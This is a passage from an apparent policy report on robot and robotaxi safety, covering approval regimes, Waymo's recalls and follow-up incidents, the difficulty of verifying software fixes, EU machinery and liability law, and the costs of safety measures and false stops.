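| Warehouse robot, EU | A notified body under the broad reading of "self-evolving", the manufacturer alone under the narrow one | Risk assessment, technical documents and tests, with detailed AI requirements due by August 2028 | Before sale, then at least every five years if a certificate is needed |
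| Warehouse robot, United States | No government body; the employer is responsible for safe use | Usually voluntary standards and the employer's own risk assessment | No approval date; OSHA can inspect the workplace later |
| Robotaxi, countries applying UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | Audited safety management, a safety case, and simulation, track and road tests | Before sale, followed by monitoring and reports |
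| Robotaxi, US federal law | Nobody approves the braking software's driving ability; the manufacturer certifies the vehicle | Compliance with federal vehicle standards | Before sale; NHTSA can investigate and order a recall later |
| Robotaxi, California | The motor vehicle department, through permits for the whole service | The company's application and testing record | Before each stage of testing and before deployment |
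| Robotaxi, Texas | The motor vehicle department, through an authorisation for the company | The company's statement about its vehicles and a plan for emergency services | Before commercial driverless operation |
| Robotaxi, Britain | The government, as part of authorising the vehicle | Evidence that it drives at least as safely as a careful and competent human | Before use; the full system is planned for late 2027, with permits for pilots until then |
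| Robotaxi, China | National ministries for the vehicle and local authorities for the service | National and local tests, with a national regulation based on the UN text in preparation | Before public service |

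## Changing the software after deployment

An assessor examines one version of a machine's software, and the manufacturer may replace that version within weeks. The new version can fix a fault, introduce one, or both. Even if the software stays the same, the machine's surroundings change, so the evidence that it is safe slowly goes out of date.

### The steps of a safety update

A recall of driverless taxis rarely requires taking the cars to a garage, because the company owns them and can send them new software. Waymo's December 2025 recall, which concerned how its cars behaved around school buses, illustrates the usual steps. Waymo described the fault and the fix in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the US regulator.

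1. Find the fault. On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on with the stop arm still out. In October, engineers investigated why such events had become more common.
2. Limit operation until a fix is ready. Waymo's chronology includes no such limit in this case.
3. Change the software. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular version.
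4. Test the new version on the situation that went wrong and on situations that the old version handled well. Waymo mentions "successful validation" but does not describe the tests.
5. Release it in stages, so that any new fault affects few cars at first. Waymo did this from 5 to 17 November.
6. Report the defect. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December, when all 3,067 cars already had the fix.

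The fault came from an earlier update, released on 20 August, that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. A test of the predictions alone might have shown an improvement. To find the fault, engineers had to test the whole encounter, including the wait.

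Releasing the August version in stages did not reveal the fault either. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September. A small group of cars is unlikely to reveal a rare fault. If 150 of 3,000 cars run a new version for a week, a fault that occurs on average once every 1,000 car-days has a 65% chance of appearing. A fault ten times rarer has only a 10% chance, yet it would occur about twice a week once the whole fleet had the update.

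Testing an update is especially slow on robots. Results vary between trials, so engineers have to repeat each one, and a failure can damage the robot or injure someone. Zhou and colleagues propose two rules for robots that improve themselves, which also make sense for ordinary updates. Whoever produces an update should have no access to the final tests, because an update can be tuned to pass them without being better. When engineers add new tests, they should also run older versions of the software on them, or compare versions only on tests that have stayed the same.

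### School buses after the fix

The correction did not end the violations. Austin's school district had counted 19 by late November 2025, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the new software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils travel to and from school, and in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) an NHTSA official asked whether it would. Waymo declined and called its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

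Waymo tested its software with the district's buses that December, but the count had reached 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In one of the January cases, the car waited until a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The recall had addressed a different cause of the same violation.

NHTSA is now examining whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knows about happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation. The event of 22 September, which Waymo counts as the first, did not lead to a citation.

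### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's construction-zone fix also failed to prevent further incidents. The dates up to June come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Later dates come mainly from Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

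| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times; Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
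| 16 June | It begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Its cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All its driverless cars have the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight more times |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway |
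| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo gave two causes in June. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car could therefore have detected the cones and still driven between them to avoid another hazard.

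The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return to freeways in July, but Waymo's filing gives the date as 25 June.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the cause of the November recall as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so recognition was still a problem five months after the first fix. Waymo also changed its operating limits on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closures, but three cars entered closed lanes three days later, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

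Waymo attributes its cars' entries into closed freeway lanes to unusual circumstances and says that none caused a collision or injury, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But a situation that is unusual for one car can be common across a fleet of 4,488, and these cars entered closed lanes 11 times in 40 days. Eleven entries without a collision are also too few to estimate the danger to road workers well, since the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence.

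California's motor vehicle department noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo. It will lift the freeway ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo is still testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The company called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Rivers reports that Waymo had no software remedy for the closed lanes at the end of November, so the recall only keeps the cars off freeways.

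Waymo filed another recall the same day, after a car following a police officer's directions at a junction was involved in a collision when something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had finished installing the fix for this problem on 6 November.

### Flooded roads

The flooded-road recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but drove in. Waymo changed its maps and weather limits the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

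These limits were a temporary remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told the company to describe that fix in an amended report.

| Recall | Stated fault | First remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Car drove on to avoid holding up a bus | New software | More violations and an NHTSA query |
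| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Car slowed for deep water without stopping | Limits based on weather and maps | Service pauses in two states |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Software missed the zone or gave priority to other hazards | Freeway restriction, then new software | 11 more entries from October |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | Software failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes | No freeway driving | Software fix in development |

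### Why the June fix looked successful

The entries in the November recall begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo's cars returned to freeways. If there were none before that, the June fix would have looked successful all summer.

The entries also came in groups. Of the 24 in the two freeway recalls, 18 happened on four days, counting the three at Burlingame among the eight in the table. One would expect this from a fleet whose cars all run the same software.

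Grouping makes a fix much harder to verify. Suppose a fleet passes freeway closures 200 times a day and the company wants to show, at 95% confidence, that a car enters a closed lane less than once in 10,000 passes. The company needs 30,000 passes without a mistake, which takes 150 days. But if those 200 passes involve only ten different closures, and all cars behave alike at the same closure, each day provides only ten independent tests, and the company would need more than eight years. The true figure is in between, since light and traffic vary from one pass to the next.

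Engineers can speed this up by running the new software on the sensor recordings from all 24 entries, varying the cones, lighting and traffic. A hundred variations of each would give 2,400 tests. These would show whether the known mistakes were fixed but could miss a new one, as happened with the school bus fix. Engineers also need to test for the opposite error, because software that gives cones too much priority might brake hard at 65 mph for one that had fallen off a lorry.

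Freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel expose the car to real closures. But a careful specialist takes over before the car reaches the workers, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done next.

No test will cover every road closure, so a company should decide before it releases a fix what would make it withdraw that fix. In April and May, Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of a group of entries into closures. In the autumn, its cars made eight entries before it changed its operating limits on 6 November. A rule that suspended freeway rides after two entries in a month would probably have taken effect sooner. The company could also close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car made a mistake there. If cars reached a closure every five minutes and the company needed 12 minutes to react, three cars would enter it instead of seven.

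### Updates in factories and warehouses

Waymo updated its whole fleet in about two weeks. Updating factory robots is harder because they often come from several makers and production has to stop during the update.

For example, a factory might have 12 robot cells and stop for maintenance for eight hours once a month. Installing an update takes 20 minutes per cell. Staff then need another hour per cell to open each gate, break each light beam, measure the arm's stopping time and compare the safety settings with the approved ones. One crew needs 16 hours to do all 12 cells, so six cells run the old version for another month. Instructions and training have to cover both versions during that month.

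Many factories avoid changing a robot cell that works. But an arm can last for decades, and after ten years it may be impossible to buy another copy of the computer that runs its AI model. A newer computer may need different software to run the same model, which can change the robot's behaviour. For instance, one method of speeding up the robot-control model π0.5 sometimes reversed its gripper command. The factory should keep a tested spare computer and a set of recorded images, so that staff can compare a replacement's output with the original's.

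A new compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can have similar effects. Sjoerd van der Zwaan of Solid Sands warns that a compiler's optimisations can alter numerical results without programmers noticing. His company sells compiler tests, but the risk is real, and a factory that compares only source code would miss these changes.

A safe machine can also become unsafe without a software change. In the palletising cell described earlier, the arm moves at 2 m/s and needs a separation of 1.96 m from people. If the factory starts packing heavier boxes and the arm takes 0.7 s and 0.7 m to stop instead of 0.5 s and 0.5 m, the required separation rises to 2.48 m. The scanner and safety PLC would still work as designed, but they would stop the arm too late. A new rack that hides approaching workers from the scanner could have the same effect. Staff should review the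 risk assessment whenever they change loads, tools, speeds or the layout.

### Substantial modification under EU law

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a company that changes a machine can take on the legal duties of its manufacturer. This happens if the change is a "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. The change must meet all of these conditions:

- It comes after the machine's sale or first use.
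- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or further measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The table applies this definition to some likely changes by a factory. An authority could judge a particular case differently.

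| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Installing an update that the manufacturer planned | No |
| Replacing the AI model that picks up brackets, with the same speed, loads and fence | Probably not, because the existing safeguards still cover the risk |
| Adding a camera that can only slow or stop the palletising arm | Probably not, because the risk does not increase |
| Removing the fence and connecting a new person detector to the safety PLC | Yes |
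| Fitting a heavier arm to a mobile robot, which then needs a counterweight | Yes, if the manufacturer did not plan for it |

The factory that removes the fence has to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and declare the modified machine safe. If the new detector uses machine learning, the factory may also need a notified body. The 2016 palletising cell would probably have to meet the new rules too if the factory modified it this way after January 2027.

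Whether an update falls within this definition depends largely on what the manufacturer "foresaw". A sentence in the manual about future AI updates would be weak evidence that it had planned a particular one. The manufacturer would do better to set limits on speed, force and working area in the original risk assessment, and to show that each update stays within them. An update is not safe just because it falls outside the definition. An employer still has to provide safe equipment, and a manufacturer remains responsible for the updates it supplies.

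### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in the sensors or surroundings that makes a system less accurate. Lenses collect dust, brakes wear and mountings shift. For example, if a camera used to detect people is mounted 3 m above the floor and a knock tips it down by one degree, the software will calculate that a person 4 m away is about 15 cm further away than they really are. Staff can detect this error by painting a mark on the floor and having the software check the mark's position each time it starts.

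Changes in the surroundings are harder to detect. For example, workers put on dark coats in winter, a supplier changes its packaging, or a warehouse replaces its lamps. A vehicle company can cause similar problems by expanding to new roads. Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September 2026, which exposed its June fix to unfamiliar roads. Unfamiliar roads cannot explain the Burlingame incident, though, because Waymo's cars had already used Bay Area freeways for a year.

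Regular tests help, but only large changes show up quickly. A warehouse might move a dummy past its robots 100 times a month and investigate if they miss it three or more times. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 3%, the warehouse has a 58% chance of detecting the change in the first month. It also has an 8% chance of a false alarm in any month when the miss rate is still 1%.

### Freezing, restricting and retraining

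Freezing the software keeps the test results valid for as long as the surroundings stay similar. This suits a robot arm behind a fence, where the factory controls the lighting, the parts and who comes in. But freezing leaves known faults in place. Van der Zwaan also points out that machines need security patches, which makes it hard to freeze one connected to a network. Keeping the safety functions on a separate computer would let the factory patch the rest with less retesting.

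Restricting the operating domain is much faster than writing new software, as Waymo's same-day response to the flood showed. It works best when the machine can easily detect whether it is inside the limit. A car's map shows which roads are freeways, so a freeway ban is easy to enforce. Waymo's limits of 6 November were harder to apply, because keeping cars away from closed lanes requires identifying which lanes are closed. Similarly, keeping warehouse robots out of one aisle is easier than keeping them off wet floors.

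Retraining can make the machine better at the task, but it takes longest and requires new tests. Rare failures provide few examples, and training too heavily on them can make the machine overreact. A company should retrain the system away from the road, since the UN rules ban driving systems that modify themselves while driving. It can then lift the restriction gradually, perhaps starting with one freeway in daylight.

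A separate safety filter can reduce retesting because its guarantee still holds when the learned controller changes, provided the conditions set out by Wan and colleagues are met. But a filter that only prevents collisions would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the closed lanes, because a car can pass between two cones without hitting anything. Developers therefore need new evidence that each new version of the driving software recognises closures.

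## What safety measures cost and who pays

The sensors, tests, staff and pauses described so far all cost money, and the company that pays for a safety measure is often not the one it protects. The table shows who usually pays first and who may end up paying.

| Cost | Who pays first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated hardware | The machine's maker or the integrator | The factory or fleet operator, through the price |
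| Integration and risk assessment | The integrator | The factory |
| Certification | The maker | Buyers, if the maker can raise its price |
| Lost output | The operator | Customers, or workers if managers raise the pace to catch up |
| Staff | The operator | Customers |
| Injuries | The injured person | Employers, makers, insurers and public health services |

### Equipment, installation and staff

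Safety hardware is cheap when makers can spread its cost over millions of machines. In its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, NHTSA estimated that stronger braking systems would add about $23 to the cost of a car. Most new cars already had the cameras and radar, so the added cost was mainly for better software. Factory equipment sells in much smaller numbers, and one safety-rated laser scanner typically costs a few thousand dollars before installation.

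Engineering time can cost more than the equipment. For the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) on the new machinery rules, manufacturers estimated the cost of their last conformity assessment. Those who assessed their own machines reported an average of 1,393 working days plus €105,000, while those who used a notified body to examine the design reported 33 days plus €275,000.

The 42-fold difference in work probably arose because the two groups made different machines, or because some of them counted design work as assessment, not because checking one's own machine takes that much more work. Conformity work may cost hundreds of thousands of euros, but the figures are too inconsistent for a factory to use in a budget.

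Staff costs are easier to estimate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average cost of a private-sector employee at about $45 an hour in early 2025, including benefits. At that rate, one remote assistant for every 43 taxis would cost about $25 per taxi per day. Waymo probably pays less, since about half of its assistants work in the Philippines.

### What an outside check adds

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that involving a notified body costs €25,000 or more per new product type. Its average of €2,467 per company comes from dividing a total of €203 million among all 82,239 machinery companies in the EU. But only makers of high-risk machines who had been certifying them without outside help would pay the extra cost, and these machines accounted for about 10% of assessments. If they came from about a tenth of the companies, those companies would pay an average of about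 €24,700 each.

The estimated benefit is less certain. The Commission calculated that mandatory outside checks would make the law 13% more effective at protecting users of these machines. It based this figure on opinions rather than accident data. Of those asked, 83% considered self-assessment effective and 94% considered outside examination effective. The industry federation Orgalim objected in its *Machinery Proposal* (2021) that the Commission relied mainly on "subjective assumptions", and it was right on this point. The final law let makers of most conventional high-risk products keep certifying them under harmonised standards, but it did not allow this for products in the two AI categories.

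The Commission gave no separate figure for those AI categories because it believed no such products were on the market yet. It expected certification to cost much less than development.

### The €600,000 estimate

Estimates of what the EU's AI rules cost a company differ by a factor of about 50. A European Commission table from 2021 gives €6,000 to €7,000 per AI application for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. *AI omnibus* (May 2026), from the technology industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE, claims that moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs.

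DIGITALEUROPE bases its figure on *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association. The research institute CEPS, which worked on the Commission's supporting study, published another estimate in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

| Source | First cost | Yearly cost | What it covers |
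|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €9,000–14,500 | €5,000–8,000 | One average AI application |
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000 | €71,400 | A completely new quality management system |
| Kilian and colleagues | Over €200,000 | About €100,000 | One medical company's certification; compliance staff at other firms |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Up to €600,000 | Up to €150,000 | Staff, certification and managers' time |

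DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) breaks its €600,000 figure into about €100,000 for compliance staff, over €200,000 for certification and 10 to 20% of managers' time. If the first two items come to €300,000, the managers' time must account for the other €300,000. The company would then be spending €1.5 million to €3 million a year on managers, which is implausible for most small firms.

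It is also doubtful that all of the €600,000 is duplicated cost. The March statement gave that amount as the initial cost of compliance, but by May DIGITALEUROPE was describing it as duplicated cost that the amendment would remove. A robot maker would still have to document its AI safety function and, in many cases, pay a notified body under the Machinery Regulation, so it would save only the cost of work it would otherwise have had to do twice.

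The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that compliance costs up to 4 to 5% of investment in high-risk AI. That share is based on an assumed average development cost of about €170,000 per AI system. The software for a humanoid costs far more, so the Commission's figures may be too low for a robot. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board also gave the impact assessment a negative opinion.

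Much of the disagreement depends on whether the company already has a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing and checking its products. CEPS stresses that only a company without one pays the full €193,000 to €330,000. An established machine builder can usually extend its existing system, while a start-up must build one. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* ignored this difference and applied a range of €320,000 to €600,000 to any company with 50 workers making a high-risk AI tool.

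Fixed costs hurt small makers more. A cost of €300,000 adds €30 to the price of each robot if the maker sells 10,000, but €3,000 if it sells 100.

### The price of a false stop

Certification costs come up once every few years, but false stops can cost money every day. Suppose a check runs ten times a second, day and night, and wrongly stops the robot once in every million checks:

10 × 86,400 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.86 false stops a day

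A warehouse with 500 such robots would have about 430 false stops a day, or one every 200 seconds. If a worker needs five minutes to reach the robot, check that the area is clear and restart it, the stops take up 36 hours of work a day. At $45 an hour, that costs about $1,600 a day, or $590,000 a year. The robots lose only 0.3% of their working time, but this rises to 1.8% if each stopped robot blocks five others.

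On a production line, one stopped robot can hold up everything behind it. Siemens's *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* estimates that an hour of downtime costs $36,000 at a consumer-goods plant and $2.3 million at a large car plant. Siemens sells products meant to reduce downtime, so it has an interest in high figures.

| Place | Cost of one five-minute stop | Cost per robot per day |
|---|---|---|
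| Warehouse | $3.75 | $3.24 |
| Consumer-goods line | $3,000 | $2,600 |
| Car assembly line | $192,000 | $166,000 |

The two figures for production lines are upper limits, because many plants keep extra parts between stations so that a short stop doesn't halt the whole line. Even so, an error rate that a warehouse can tolerate could make a check unusable in a car plant.

The operator could make the check less sensitive. Suppose this removes 90% of the warehouse's false stops, saving $532,000 a year, but raises the share of real hazards that the check misses from 1% to 3%. If somebody steps into a robot's path once a day, misses rise from about four a year to 11. If one miss in ten injures someone, the change causes about 0.7 extra injuries a year. The US National Safety Council put the average cost of a work injury that needed medical attention at $43,000 in 2023, so the extra injuries would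 cost about $31,000 a year.

On these assumptions, making the check less sensitive saves 17 times as much money as it costs. The calculation is misleading because it leaves out pain and treats every injury as average. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $13.2 million in 2023. At that value, the saving disappears if about one in 19 of the extra injuries is fatal.

An operator cannot legally weaken a required safety function just because a cost-benefit calculation supports it, but the calculation helps explain why people do it. The warehouse manager deals with 430 stops a day and may work there for a year without seeing an injury. Fewer stops help the manager's budget, while an injured worker suffers the pain and often loses some income.

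It is better to reduce the time and staff effort lost to false stops. The robot can slow down first and stop only if the danger persists, provided it still has room to brake. It can also restart by itself once a separate safety-rated sensor confirms the area is clear. If that takes ten seconds, the fleet loses 1.2 robot-hours a day to the 430 stops and needs no staff to restart the robots.

### When machines may not work everywhere

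Some safety measures cost money by restricting where or how fast a machine can work, and humanoids are the clearest case. Mint reports that Agility plans to go public at a valuation of $2.5 billion and that Morgan Stanley expects a billion humanoids by 2050. Such hopes depend on humanoids working among people, but Agility's robots at the auto-parts factory work in a cage.

A humanoid that needs 4.2 m of clear space in every direction takes up about 55 m², which costs $5,500 a year at an assumed annual rent of $100 per square metre. The larger loss is that a caged humanoid cannot share people's aisles and workbenches, so the factory might do better with a conventional arm.

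Some companies avoid this cost by choosing a different use or design. Noble Machines is developing a humanoid for dangerous places such as mines, where replacing a person may itself prevent injuries. Cobot's wheeled robots move at walking speed and have a weak grip, so they can do less harm but also lift less.

Slowing a robot near people costs less than caging it. Suppose an arm takes ten seconds per part and spends six of them moving. At a quarter of its normal speed, each part takes 28 seconds. If the arm slows only when people are nearby, and they are nearby for 10% of the shift, it produces 6.4% fewer parts. This lowers the line's output if other machines have to wait for the arm, but costs almost nothing if the arm is usually ahead of them.

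Robotaxi companies lose some of their most valuable trips when their cars are kept off freeways. Before the November suspension, Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to WFTV (2026). Koopman, quoted there, said airport trips account for a "huge fraction" of the value Waymo could gain, and freeways are important for reaching airports.

Suppose an airport trip earns $50 and takes 25 minutes by freeway or 45 minutes on ordinary streets. Keeping the car off the freeway cuts its income from $120 an hour to $67, ignoring the time between trips. Each passenger loses 20 minutes, and some will choose another service. Road workers benefit most from the restriction and pay nothing for it, so a company that considers only its own income will tend to lift it too early.

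### Injuries in robotic warehouses

The best-known injury figures for robotic warehouses come from Amazon. Most of the dispute over them is about the pace of human work rather than collisions with robots. In many Amazon warehouses, robots bring shelves to workers who stand at fixed stations, so the workers walk less but may repeat the same movements faster.

Reveal's *How Amazon hid its safety crisis* (Evans, 2020) used Amazon's internal records from 2016 to 2019 and found that the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher in warehouses with robots than in those without. But Amazon later said that in 2022, its sites with robots had 15% fewer recordable injuries per hour worked than its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that kept people off work.

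Both claims could be true, because they cover different years and use different measures. The buildings also differ in size, age and the goods they handle, so comparing averages cannot show what effect the robots had.

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a statistical study of Amazon warehouses, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe ones. At those rates, a warehouse that had 30 of each before introducing robots would have 18 severe injuries and 53 less severe ones afterward, raising the total from 60 to 71. This fits the idea that robots take over walking and heavy lifting while the work left to people becomes faster and more repetitive.

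*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by a US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders, blamed the pace of work for injuries at Amazon's warehouses. It said the warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that an internal Amazon study had linked speed to injuries. Amazon called the report wrong and said a later review had found the internal study's analysis faulty. The company also says its recordable injury rate fell by 30% between 2019 and 2023, but this does not answer the committee's comparison, because a falling rate can still be higher than other companies' rates.

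These injuries can cost far more than the false stops. At a warehouse with 1,000 workers, where six in every 100 are injured each year, the injuries cost about $2.6 million at the National Safety Council's average cost per injury. A better person detector would prevent few of them, because most back and shoulder strains do not involve a robot hitting anyone. Slower work targets, job rotation and better-designed workstations would probably prevent more. If managers make up for robot stops by raising workers' targets, a measure that prevents collisions could increase strain injuries.

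### Who is liable after an accident

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Older products, such as the 2016 palletising cell, remain under the 1985 directive unless somebody substantially modifies them after the new rules apply.

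The new directive treats software as a product, so an injured worker may have a claim against the company that supplied the AI model as well as the robot's maker. A maker can also be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply a necessary safety update, while it still controls the software. A company that substantially modifies a machine can become liable as its manufacturer.

Suppose a warehouse robot's person detector fails and the robot breaks a worker's leg. The worker would find it very hard to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. The directive helps in two ways:

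- If the worker presents a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the technical questions make proof excessively difficult, the worker may only have to show that a defect was likely.

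The maker can try to disprove these presumptions. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026) add in *EU Trends and Developments* that a breach of the Machinery Regulation or the AI Act bears directly on whether a court finds a product defective. Missing test records can therefore expose a maker to damages as well as a fine.

The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on AI safety decisions for a year, but an injured worker generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A worker who waits 18 months may find that the most useful data are gone. The employer and the maker should save the robot's records immediately after any injury.

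Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. A factory cannot use it to recover the cost of false stops or damage to equipment used only for business. Whether the factory can recover those losses depends on its contract with the supplier, so a buyer should negotiate a maximum false-stop rate before signing.

### What insurance covers

In the United States, an employer's workers' compensation insurance usually pays for an injury regardless of fault. In return, the worker generally cannot sue the employer but may still sue the robot's maker or integrator. Insurers charge large employers more after frequent claims, which gives them a reason to prevent injuries. A small warehouse's premium may hardly change after one accident, so its owner has less incentive.

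California requires companies that operate driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. One serious accident can cost more. Fortune reported in 2024 that Cruise had agreed to pay over $8 million to a pedestrian its taxi had dragged. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the victim does not have to wait while the companies dispute whether the software was at fault.

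Humanoids are hard to insure because they have almost no accident history. Mint reports that makers told the Wall Street Journal they knew of no one who had been seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. But even if an insurer had data on 1,000 robots that each worked for a year without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as three serious injuries per 1,000 robots a year, at 95% confidence. With an average claim of $1 million, the expected cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to $3,000 per robot a year. An insurer would probably charge towards the upper end or require the robot to work inside a cage.

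### Schedules and the Figure lawsuit

For a start-up, the delay from meeting a safety standard can cost more than the certificate. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* says that a company realistically needs six to 12 months to implement a single technical standard. If a humanoid maker spends $5 million a month, a six-month delay costs it $30 million, while the notified body charges perhaps €25,000 or more. Managers under pressure to ship therefore have a strong reason to postpone safety work or do less of it.

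Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a California federal court in November 2025. According to CNBC's report on the complaint, he had warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also said that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

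Gruendel says that Figure showed two prospective investors a safety plan he had prepared, then "gutted" it after they invested. He claims that the company dismissed him in September 2025, days after he made his most direct and best-documented safety complaints. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court.

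The complaint gives only Gruendel's side, and a company can have legitimate reasons to change a safety plan, such as a redesign of the robot. If Figure did redesign its robot, dated records of the change, the reasons for it and the tests of the new design would support its defence. An investor could ask for the same records before paying, and could hold back part of the money until an independent assessor had tested the emergency stop, so that a delay in the safety work would delay that part of the funding.
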